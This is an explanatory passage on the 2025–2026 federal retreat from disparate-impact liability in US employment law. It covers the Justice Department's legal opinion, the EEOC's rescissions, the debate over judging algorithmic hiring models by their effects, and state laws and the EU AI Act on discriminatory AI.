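In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the theory from its Title VI regulations, which cover organisations that receive federal money, according to National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025).

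In an opinion on Title VII issued on 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone. In its view, Title VII remains valid if courts use disparate impact only to uncover practices that probably involve intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government describes the opinion somewhat more broadly, as declaring disparate-impact liability under Title VII unconstitutional.

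The opinion would make all three steps of a case harder for plaintiffs. They would have to show from the outset that the practice itself caused the disparity. Employers would need only a rational reason for a practice, not a pressing one. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. Plaintiffs would have to prove that their alternative works just as well, including on cost.

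Other agencies and the EEOC itself then acted:

- On 30 June, the EEOC withdrew guidance that was nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).
- In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which employers give the demographic make-up of their workforce. It argued that the burden outweighs any benefit and that the reports may be unconstitutional.
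- The OPM, which manages the federal civil service, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.
- In October, the EEOC's vote to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records became public, as reported by Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

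The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the plan to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC notes that the rescission wouldn't change how other agencies apply the guidelines.

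None of this repeals the 1991 statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII and state claims survive. Courts don't have to follow the opinion. Mobley's age and disability claims rest on other statutes, which neither the opinion nor the Uniform Guidelines cover.

### Should effects be enough for liability?

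The constitutional argument against disparate impact is that it pushes employers to discriminate. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears lawsuits may adjust its results by race. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

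That danger is real, but the 1991 law already limits it with a defence designed so that employers don't need quotas. An employer can keep a job-related test despite a disparity, unless someone identifies an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to use.

The proposed replacement is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel lists high-school diplomas and aptitude tests among the requirements that courts should presume to be job-related, and those are very close to the two requirements that the Supreme Court struck down. The Office responds that Duke Power probably did intend to discriminate, since it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though it accepted the finding that there was no such intent.

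Trained models strengthen the case for judging discrimination by its effects. The health-cost model disadvantaged Black patients because its target was poorly chosen, although its developer showed no sign of wanting to give them less care. A rule that applies only where intent is probable gives a company little legal reason to look for such a fault.

It is unclear whether a company may choose a model because it is less discriminatory. Suppose an employer trains two equally accurate models and chooses the one with the smaller racial gap. The Uniform Guidelines recommend that choice. But the Office of Legal Counsel says that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, which could make the same choice unlawful. The Office also says that refusing an equally good alternative with less disparate impact can be evidence of discrimination,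 so the employer could be accused of discrimination whichever model it chose.

Bloomberg Government reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, and Husch Blackwell reports that former EEOC leaders call it a risk to employers. A company that stops testing to satisfy the federal government may have no evidence to defend itself in a private lawsuit. It would be sensible to distinguish choosing a better rule before anyone applies from changing the results once the employer knows who would benefit, as New Haven did, but the opinion doesn't clearly do so.

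### State laws and the EU AI Act

States can enforce their own laws regardless of what federal agencies do, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to such systems, require employers to keep related records for four years, and make testing for bias relevant to a claim or defence. After the June 2026 ruling against Workday, California law may also protect applicants outside the state if a company does the screening in California.

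Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It specifically bans using postcodes as a proxy for such a group. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covered lending, housing and other important decisions as well as employment. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026 so it could reconsider the requirements.

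The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, with the first bans taking effect in February 2025. The Act classes most systems for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and requires their developers to examine the training data for bias. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act leaves the existing rules on direct and indirect discrimination in place, so people could still sue over a discriminatory model during a delay.
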